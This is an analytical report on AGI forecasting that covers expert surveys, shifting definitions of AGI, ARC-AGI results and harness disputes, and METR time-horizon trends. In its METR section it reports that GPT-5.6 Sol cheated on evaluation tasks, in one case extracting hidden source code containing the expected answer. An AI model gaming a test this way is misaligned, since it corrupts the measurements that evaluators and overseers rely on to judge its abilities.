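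Interviews can show more clearly where experts disagree. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Most of them expected AI agents to get better at coding and mathematics and eventually to develop AI by themselves. They disagreed about what would happen next, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. This looks like a real disagreement about how AI research works, although 25 interviews can't show how common each view is.

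Experts given the same definition of AGI can still disagree about what its words mean. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't originally trained for. On that definition, 22.3% said AGI already exists, another 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% said nobody could build it. Researchers who disagree about whether AGI exists now can look at the same systems, so much of their disagreement is probably about how wide "a wide range" has to be. The poll is small, but it shows why it helps to ask people what they think a system still can't do.

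### Whether the surveys are still useful

A small change in the question can double the estimated time to HLMI. The answers may therefore seem to depend more on the questionnaire than on AI, and someone could conclude that the surveys are worthless.

A measurement with a large error can still show change if the error stays about the same, just as a clock that is ten minutes fast can time a race. AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost identical for this reason. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues changed many of the questions for their own 2019 survey, including the definition of HLMI. These changes make it hard to compare their results with those of the other surveys.

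Between 2022 and 2023, the date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier and the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. Both changes were statistically significant among people who answered in the fixed-probabilities format. Even the format that tends to produce later dates put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined the year before. AI Impacts surveyed researchers from six publication venues in 2023, up from two, but those from the old and new venues gave similar answers. Both dates moved earlier again in the 2024 survey. These shifts are very hard to explain by wording, because the wording didn't change.

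From 2016 to 2022, however, the date for HLMI moved one year earlier, while the date for full automation moved 28 years later. Someone who saw only the full automation question would have concluded that researchers were becoming more sceptical. The error in at least one question must have changed over those six years, so a change in the dates is better evidence when it appears in the answers to both questions.

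Survey answers are evidence about what researchers believe, and researchers could all be wrong. The 2023 survey came a year after ChatGPT, when AI was constantly in the news. Researchers' dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. Most of these tasks were expected within about ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the general excitement may still have affected the distant, abstract milestones more.

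Sarma and colleagues mention another reason for doubt, which is that past predictions tended to put AGI about 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made. The evidence for this pattern comes from a small set of predictions, and the AI Impacts surveys don't fit it well, since the predicted time to HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024.

Grace says that people should treat the survey answers as rough estimates, which often call for more careful analysis rather than action on the exact numbers. She adds that policymakers have to rely on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision.

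Some claims hold whether the survey supplies the years or the probabilities. In 2023, the median researcher asked about tasks gave HLMI at least a 10% chance within ten years in both formats, which was enough to make early arrival worth planning for. When the question was about occupations, the median answer for the same ten years was 0%, so anyone who quotes the 10% should also say that it is about tasks.

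## When the definition of success is changed

AI Impacts has kept its survey questions almost unchanged, but people are rarely so careful with the goal itself. When they change the standard for success after others have started trying to meet it, critics accuse them of *moving the goalposts*. The phrase suggests cheating, but it covers four different changes:

- People learn that a test was a poor stand-in for the ability they cared about, and replace it (a correction).
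- People raise the bar so that they don't have to admit a machine has succeeded (an evasion).
- People lower the bar so that they can say a machine has succeeded.
- The standard is still "better than people", but people have improved because they now work with AI.

Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* describes how the definition of AGI has gradually become easier to meet. AGI once meant a machine that could do anything a person could, including making coffee or fixing a car. When robotics fell behind, most of the field narrowed the term to tasks that people do at a computer, and more recently to most of the economically valuable ones. Each change brings the expected date of AGI closer, even if AI makes no progress. Changing the definition can be reasonable if people announce it, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they excluded motor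 skills.

The effect of a rising human baseline is easy to underestimate. Narayanan and Kapoor, who write the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, call humans "a moving target" because people move to new tasks as AI makes the old ones cheap. People also use AI to get better at the old ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's output in some job is half a professional's and grows by 30% a year. It would match today's professionals in 2.6 years. If the professionals also improve by 20% a year, catching up would take 8.7 years. AI alone can never beat a professional who uses the same AI, as long as the professional adds something. The Forecasting Research Institute's fixed 2025 standard avoids this problem.

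### The AI effect

People often stop treating a problem as a sign of intelligence once a machine has solved it, a tendency known as the *AI effect*. Alan Turing made a similar point in a 1948 report, writing that people are little tempted to see intelligence in behaviour they can explain and predict. In her 1979 history *Machines Who Think*, Pamela McCorduck recalled that whenever somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, critics said that it wasn't thinking. In the same year, Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* popularised a remark by the computer scientist Larry Tesler that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Tesler later said he had really been talking about intelligence, which he described as whatever machines haven't done yet.

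The AI effect is the tendency to stop treating a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Knowing how the machine does the task is a bad reason to change one's mind, since a full explanation of the brain wouldn't make people any less intelligent. A good reason is that the explanation sometimes shows the task was easier to solve by narrow methods than people had thought.

In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser writes that the field used to redraw the line between machines and people after each advance to keep the two apart, but that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

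### Telling a correction from an evasion

To tell these apart, it helps to ask whether the person said in advance that meeting the old criterion would be enough, and whether the consequences they expected from meeting it followed.

| Said in advance to be enough? | Did the expected consequences follow? | What a new criterion amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Evasion |
| Yes | No | Correction, though the person should admit the mistake |
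| No | Either | No goalpost has moved |

The questions only work for one person or organisation at a time, because if one researcher says a test is enough and another later denies it, neither has changed their mind. It may also take years to find out whether the consequences followed.

Chess is a fairly clear case in which changing the definition of success was a correction. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote in 1958 that anyone who devised a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". Douglas Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might prefer to talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by searching up to 200 million positions a second. It couldn't discuss poetry or any other subject, so winning at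 chess had not required general intelligence. Hofstadter had already changed his mind in 1996, after Deep Blue's first match against Kasparov, and said publicly that he used to think chess required thought.

The Turing test is harder to judge. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran the five-minute test that GPT-4.5 passed. They recruited 126 students and 158 people from an online research platform, and analysed 1,023 games in which a judge questioned a person and a machine at the same time.

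| Machine | How often judges took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told only to seem human | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, told only to seem human | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told only to seem human | 21% |

The character was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang and didn't pretend to know much. In 1950, Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of correctly identifying the human after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that target even without the character, with judges correct 64% of the time. But judges were correct only 77% of the time against ELIZA, so 70% was an easy target.

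Turing treated the test as more or less sufficient for intelligence. As Jones and Bergen explain, he thought that if judges couldn't tell the machine from the human, they would have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block had rejected that view by 1981, so people who agree with them can dismiss the 2025 result without changing their standard. A forecaster who insists on the Loebner-style test that Metaculus wrote into its question in 2020 can do the same.

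GPT-4.5 could talk about almost any subject, much as Turing had imagined, but the judges made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Judges who picked a witness as the human because it *didn't* know something were among the most accurate. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness, and suggest that people may now see social intelligence as the hardest human quality to imitate. That resembles the AI effect, but the judges may also have been sensible to ask few questions about knowledge or reasoning, since a sum that both witnesses can do won't tell them apart. Replacing the Turing test as a measure of AGI therefore looks mostly like a correction.

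### ARC-AGI, a test that its designers keep replacing

François Chollet, who defines AGI by how efficiently a system learns new skills, released the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the series. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains what each version is for.

| Version | What the test-taker does | What it is meant to measure |
|---|---|---|
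| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Works out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, which takes people about 30 seconds | Solving simple but unfamiliar problems |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Does the same with several interacting rules, which takes people about 300 seconds | Deeper reasoning in several steps |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Plays unfamiliar games with no instructions and no stated goal | Exploring, modelling the game, setting goals and planning |

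Models have taken less time to score well on each version of ARC-AGI than on the one before. The first version was about five years old when a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% in December 2024, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI*. On the second, leading models went from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, reports an intermediate score of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. On the third, the best score at release was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% when it used OpenAI's own system for managing context, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

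The third version scores efficiency as well as success. For each level the AI completes, ARC Prize divides the number of actions a typical successful human player needed by the number the AI needed, then squares the result. An AI that takes 20 actions where the human took 10 gets (10/20)² = 25%. ARC Prize stops a run at five times the human number, so even the slowest success earns about (1/5)² = 4%. Opus 4.6's total of 0.50% therefore means that it completed hardly any levels.

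The gap between Astra's two scores comes from the *harness*, the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official harness threw away a model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its older moves too. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long histories, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in reply, ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted general settings that any customer can use. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses. The rules changed after the results came in, but the change looks like a correction, because people use the model with those settings and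 ARC Prize labels each score.

News reports didn't always include the labels. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW admits that it had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

Reports should also state how they define the human standard. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) claims that "Humans score 100%", but the foundation kept a game if at least two of ten testers solved it completely. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

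#### Why ARC Prize doesn't call Astra AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. With OpenAI's context management, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of game levels. The foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating AI from people, and says it was wrong. But it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

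The meaning of "efficiently" also depends on what people count. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while human testers received roughly $13 per attempted game before bonuses. Astra's cost per game was therefore about 26 times the human cost, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows at most five times.

ARC Prize's earlier statements make it harder to say whether it has changed its definition of success. In December 2024, Chollet wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that passing the first test "does not equate to achieving AGI". Willison (2025) quotes him describing that test as the most basic assessment of its kind. ARC Prize also says it made clear when it launched the third version that a near-perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The launch announcement doesn't include this warning, although ARC Prize may have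 given it elsewhere.

Other statements came closer to setting a threshold for AGI. ARC Prize wrote on its preview page for the third version, *ARC-AGI-3*, that people can declare AGI when a system "matches the learning efficiency of humans". In April 2026, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* said that AGI "is here when a system can learn like a human", and called the data on human players the "receipt" showing that AGI hadn't arrived. A reader could reasonably have concluded that human-level efficiency on these games would count as AGI. The foundation hasn't contradicted itself, because its definition was always broader than the games. But it was quicker to treat a low score as proof that AGI hadn't arrived than a high score as proof that it had.

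There are also good reasons to replace the tests. The foundation believes that developers trained models on many similar puzzles, deliberately or not. It noticed Google's Gemini 3 using the correct number code for ARC colours in its reasoning, though neither ARC nor the code was in the prompt. The next tests may cover open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself. Both are useful to measure, but most people can't do AI research, so requiring it for AGI would set a higher standard than ARC Prize's own definition.

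### Claims that AGI is already here

Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego wrote the February 2026 comment in *Nature* that Ord mentions. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they looked for breadth across many subjects and real competence within them. They don't require perfection, a body or mastery of everything, because individual people lack at least one of these and still count as intelligent. They conclude that current language models have general intelligence if individual humans do.

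Other people have used much easier or much harder standards. R&D World reports that Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, said AGI had been achieved, but by AGI he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He said 100,000 such agents would have no chance of building Nvidia. Musser collected reactions to Astra in September, after OpenAI said AGI may have arrived or be imminent.

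| Who | Verdict | What the verdict relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, 2023 | Here | Doing things that a system wasn't directly trained to do |
| Chen and colleagues, 2026 | Here | The breadth and depth of an individual person |
| Jensen Huang, 2026 | Here | Creating one short-lived hit app |
| Greg Brockman of OpenAI, 2026 | 70% to 80% of the way | Almost any intellectual task done on a computer |
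| Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, 2025 | Not close | Reliability outside what a system was trained on |
| Joscha Bach, AI researcher, 2026 | Not here | Learning and reasoning better from much less data |

Most of these verdicts are compatible. A model can have a person's breadth, as Chen and colleagues require, and still need training on most of the internet first, which is Bach's objection. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, told Musser that everything Astra does, he could do himself, only more slowly, and that it lacks a creative spark. If the standard is one person, matching Goertzel's abilities would be a strong argument that a model is AGI.

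Chen and Marcus disagree about what models' mistakes show, as well as what "general intelligence" means. Chen's group think mistakes don't rule out general intelligence, since people also have false memories and biases. Marcus argues that models fail systematically when a problem differs from their training data, and cites an image model that drew five hands when asked for three. Researchers can test his claim by measuring how often models fail on new kinds of problems. Marcus made his argument in October 2025, before Astra learned unfamiliar games with so few moves, so his examples and general claim need checking against newer systems.

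A few denials don't depend on test results. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, argue that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective. On that view, no single system's score could show that AI has matched it, and forecasters would have to predict something else, such as how well groups work with and without AI.

### Commercial motives

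Many of the people who judge whether AGI has arrived have something to gain from the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI companies' valuations may rest partly on promises of AGI, so failing to declare it could be costly. Such promises also help Nvidia sell chips. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher ARC score, and its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes the ARC Prize president saying the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

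Companies can also have a financial reason to set a higher bar for AGI. Before Microsoft and OpenAI changed their contract, Microsoft stood to lose rights if OpenAI declared AGI. Johnson reports that Chen and colleagues accuse industry leaders of demanding perfect reliability or revolutionary discoveries because those would be profitable, even though nobody demands them of an ordinary intelligent person.

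The people who run the tests and those who criticise the companies have interests too. ARC Prize asked for donations on the same page that said AGI "remains unsolved", and offered to fund a new game with every gift above $5,000. The foundation exists to measure the gap between AI and people, so it has a reason to keep finding one. Marcus has criticised this approach to AI for decades and would lose some credibility if he conceded.

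Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that vagueness has commercial value. Promises about a distant and poorly defined technology are nearly impossible to check, so they can keep attracting investment after a disappointment. A company with a narrow product, such as insulin, can't redefine success so easily. The argument is plausible, but it is based on industry statements and documents, and Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't measure whether vaguer promises raise more money.

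When someone stands to benefit from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. OpenAI stood to benefit from its complaint about the ARC harness, but Chollet still accepted much of its argument.

### What happens to old forecasts

In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. Anyone can check that forecast because they specified an event and a deadline. It was wrong, since no computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997. Chess turned out to be a poor test of intelligence, but that does not change the result of the forecast.

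A forecast of "AGI by 2026" is much harder to score, because its author could claim success by adopting Chen's standard and a critic could call it a failure by adopting Bach's. Even a forecast that names a test may not be specific enough. Suppose that in March 2026 someone gave a 10% chance that AI would score at least 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The forecaster gets an excellent (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if the standard harness is used, since AI fell short on it, but a terrible (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if OpenAI's context management is allowed, since AI succeeded with it.

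Nobody can choose fairly between those scores after seeing the results. The forecaster would have had to specify the test version, the permitted harness and the human baseline in March. If a criterion later turns out to be poor, forecasters can write a new question and still score the old one as worded.

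## How fast progress makes forecasts go out of date

People can score a forecast with a fixed test and date, but it may stop being a good guide long before that date. Fast progress in AI causes this in three ways. Models get too good for the tests that track them, the trend looks different depending on which years a forecaster includes, and new models come out before people have finished forecasting them.

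### When the measure runs out

Many forecasters rely on METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe how METR first estimated it. They put together 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, while speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes about eight hours. Skilled professionals did most of the tasks, and the researchers recorded how long the successful attempts took. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each model's results:

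P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is usually four to six times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours and an 80% horizon of 24 minutes would have about a 23% chance of success on an eight-hour task.

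METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long a model can work alone, and that AI usually finishes much faster than a person. A model with that horizon is also more likely to succeed at some two-hour tasks than others, rather than having even odds on each. On tasks of about that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

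The human times also come from people who are new to the project. When Kwa and colleagues tested real repairs to METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers, and the AI's results fitted the contractors' times better. At those ratios, a 16-hour horizon would correspond to about one to three hours of work for someone who knows the code.

METR estimates the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%. This requires tasks that the model often fails, and METR has few of them left. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set to 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more, and it had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. In February it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% point at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude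 Mythos and a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

Because so few tasks are informative, small decisions in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake in March, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

A decision about cheating made a far bigger difference in June, when METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

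| What METR does with the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. In January, METR estimated that the trend since 2024 was one doubling every 89 days, and at that rate 4.6 doublings would take more than a year.

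METR published a further update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse at work that depends on judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks should help METR measure stronger models, but a steady trend on work that a computer can mark is weak evidence of when AI will be good at choosing a research direction.

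### Which stretch of the trend to extend

Suppose that the best model in May 2026 had a horizon of exactly 16 hours, and a forecaster wants to know when one will reach a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon has to grow 10.4-fold, which is 3.4 doublings. In general:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

METR's January update gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts.

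| Trend since | Doubling time | Time to a working week (40 hours) | Time to a working month (167 hours) | Time to a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 9 months | 22 months | 45 months |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6 months | 15 months | 30 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4 months | 10 months | 20 months |

A model would reach a time horizon of one working month in about March 2027 on the shortest trend and March 2028 on the longest. For a working year, the gap between the two dates grows to two years. The starting value is also uncertain. Opus 4.6's confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so even if everyone agreed on the 131-day doubling time, a working month could be anywhere from 6 to 21 months away.

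It isn't obvious which trend to use. The long one includes more models, but it starts with GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon and was trained very differently from today's models. The short one reflects current methods better but relies on few data points. Kwa and colleagues used both in March 2025. On the long trend, their central estimate for a one-month horizon was mid-2029. On the 2024–2025 trend, they put about half the probability on late 2026 and 2027, but they had little confidence in that result because it came from only seven leading models.

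Some researchers leave out the unreliable values. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper about how coding agents affect the software business, extends the trends since 2019 and 2023 but omits every model above 16 hours. This is statistically sensible, but it excludes the models that would first show a change in the trend.

Even estimates of past progress can change. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 and 185 days for 2024. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much. When METR changed its tasks five months later, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. This made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The projected date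 for models to complete tasks that take a working month moved about two months closer, even though the models were the same.

Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes people also aren't equally hard for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This is a reason for caution about trends that start in 2023, when GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes. But the easier range doesn't explain the recent speed, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it, at 60 minutes, in February 2025. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours a year later, which is roughly one doubling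 every 100 days. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the growth is exponential.

#### The horizon that AGI would need

A forecaster also has to decide how long a horizon would be enough, and nobody knows. Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because new employees often start to become useful after about that long. They also cite the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued that if an AI could outperform most knowledgeable people on any task those people had a month to do, it would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. But Ngo was writing about all kinds of tasks, and METR's are mostly about software, so Kwa and colleagues accept that a one-month horizon on their tasks would not be the same as one on all tasks.

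The AI Futures Project has changed its view of the time horizon an automated coder would need. In their April update, Kokotajlo and colleagues report that Kokotajlo cut his required 80% horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his estimate of one doubling every four months. By August, Lifland and colleagues were saying it was unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder.

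They add that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings will speed up. Suppose the next doubling takes four months. If every later one does too, the horizon will grow about a thousandfold in 40 months. If each doubling instead takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite on the same date. The first few doublings are so similar in the two cases that it would be hard to tell them apart using METR's noisy measurements.

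Naam's doubts about benchmarks apply to all of these calculations. He says that between June and October 2026, the length of real tasks inside OpenAI that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If he is right, even the most carefully chosen doubling time would give dates that are too early for ordinary jobs.

### Forecasts that are out of date before they appear

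Between 20 April and 11 May, LEAP asked its experts to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of 2026. The best at the start of the survey was 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the early version of Claude Mythos. Forecasting Research Institute staff noted that this was already close to the experts' forecast for December.

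The experts seem to have had the slow, long-run trend in mind. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes 1.2 doublings, which over the remaining 255 days means one doubling every 216 days. If they had used METR's 131-day doubling time, they would have answered 5.8 hours, and with the 89-day one, about 11 hours.

The jump also looked more sudden than it was. METR needs at least one to two weeks to test a model and doesn't test every important one, so the 1.5 hours in the question may not have been the best that existing models could do.

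Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, felt that her own forecast was too conservative less than two months after making it. In January, her median forecast for the best 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. At the time, the best measured model had a horizon of about five hours. METR then measured a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra didn't take that exact figure literally, but she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering already felt much too conservative.

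People outside the companies are at a further disadvantage because the best models may be secret. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports on METR's 11-week investigation, published on 5 November, which found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October. These models contributed to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, but someone who looked only at public models could have seen steady progress apart from a single jump at Mythos.

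Large surveys have the longest delays. AI Impacts collected the answers to its latest survey in December 2024 and published them 21 months later. A horizon that doubles every 131 days grows about 30-fold in that time. The survey is still good evidence of what researchers believed in 2024, but most of them would have seen much new evidence by the time the results came out.

### How the dates have moved

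Metaculus has one of the longest public records of changing AGI forecasts. In a 2025 review of expert forecasts, Todd noted that Metaculus users expected AGI in about 50 years in 2020, but by the end of 2024 their median forecast was 2031. In the spring of 2022, when Google and DeepMind announced several unusually versatile models, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" dropped from the early 2040s to the late 2020s within weeks.

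More recently, the two Metaculus medians have moved in opposite directions. Between October 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved from October 2027 to August 2028, while the median for the harder question, about the first general AI system, moved from June 2033 to October 2032. The easier milestone was forecast to be about two years away at both times. The easier question still requires a demanding Turing test that nobody has much reason to run, and each month without one pushes the likely date back, so the later median doesn't necessarily mean that forecasters thought AI was progressing more slowly.

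Kokotajlo's forecasts have also moved both ways.

| When | Event | Kokotajlo's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | Median 2028 |
| November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% chance before 2029 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown |

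The event varies from row to row, so only a change between forecasts of the same event is a real revision. Kokotajlo moved his date later during 2025 and earlier twice in 2026. Lifland's forecast for the automated coder moved by a similar amount in April. Their reasons included METR's new tasks, results for newly tested models and a shorter estimate of the current doubling time. Kokotajlo also had a different kind of reason, as he had changed his opinion about the target and lowered his requirement for an automated coder.

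### When a revision is a fault

Whether these changes are a sign that the forecasters don't know what they are doing depends on how much a sensible forecaster should expect their own forecast to change.

In the invented forecast from the start of this report, the chance of AGI was 30% by the end of 2031, 50% by 2035 and 75% by 2045. Suppose 2031 ends without AGI and the forecaster has learned nothing else. An arrival by 2031 is now ruled out, so the probability of each later period is divided by the remaining 70%. The chance of AGI by 2035 falls from 50% to 20/70, or about 29%, and the median moves from 2035 to around 2041, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

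They could also have seen in 2026 that this was the likelier outcome. But they would have seen a 30% chance that AGI would arrive by 2031, which would raise the probability of "AGI by 2035" to 100%. Weighted by how likely each outcome is, the two revisions cancel:

0.7 × 29% + 0.3 × 100% ≈ 50%

Whatever evidence may arrive, a coherent forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely they think each one is. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise their probability. They can still think a small move in one direction is likely, as long as a less likely but larger move in the other direction balances it. The rule doesn't apply to medians, so a forecaster's median can drift in a direction they expected.

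#### Repeated moves in one direction

A forecaster who repeatedly moves their date earlier may be reacting too little each time, but a short run of such changes is weak evidence of this. If every revision were equally likely to go either way, three in a row would go the same way 25% of the time, and eight in a row less than 1% of the time. The AI Impacts date for high-level machine intelligence has moved earlier three times in a row, which alone is weak evidence of underreaction. Counting many forecasters who all moved earlier adds little, because they were reacting to the same few models.

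Repeated revisions of AGI forecasts towards earlier dates don't show that the next revision will go the same way. Forecasters whose dates were too late might correct the whole error at once, or overcorrect. Someone confident that the dates will keep getting earlier should give an earlier date now.

The November revisions are an interesting case because the critics and the forecasters largely agree about the direction. Lifland and colleagues say that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November 2026 at under 4%. They then estimated from METR's report that this had happened. A surprise like that should change a forecast a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster trusted their model 85%, and gave 15% to a rival model under which the chance of such a speed-up was 40%. Afterwards,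 their trust in the rival should be:

0.15 × 40% / (0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4%) ≈ 64%

But thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who had to make a major revision had been wrong beforehand, because much of the evidence was already public. Six weeks earlier, the document that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. He has a point about the timing, but Anthropic was describing its own progress. METR, a separate organisation that had spent 11 weeks looking inside the company, could reasonably persuade people whom Anthropic hadn't. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, so it justifies a smaller revision than an exact measurement would.

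#### Frequent revision

A coherent forecaster on a long-running question should change their forecast quite often, even though this can make them look unreliable. If they start with probability *p* and eventually learn the answer, the squares of all their revisions, which measure how much the forecast moved, should add up to *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is because a coherent forecaster can't predict a revision from earlier ones, so the expected squares add up to the variance of the outcome.

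For a forecast that starts at 50%, the expected total of the squared changes is 0.25. A single jump of 50 points when the question is resolved gives 0.5² = 0.25, and so do 25 revisions of ten points each (25 × 0.1²). Someone could therefore change their forecast by ten points twice a year for 12 years without showing signs of overreaction. If their total was far above 0.25 on many questions, they would probably be reacting to noise. This test needs many questions and AGI is only one, so it can't yet show that anyone is overreacting.

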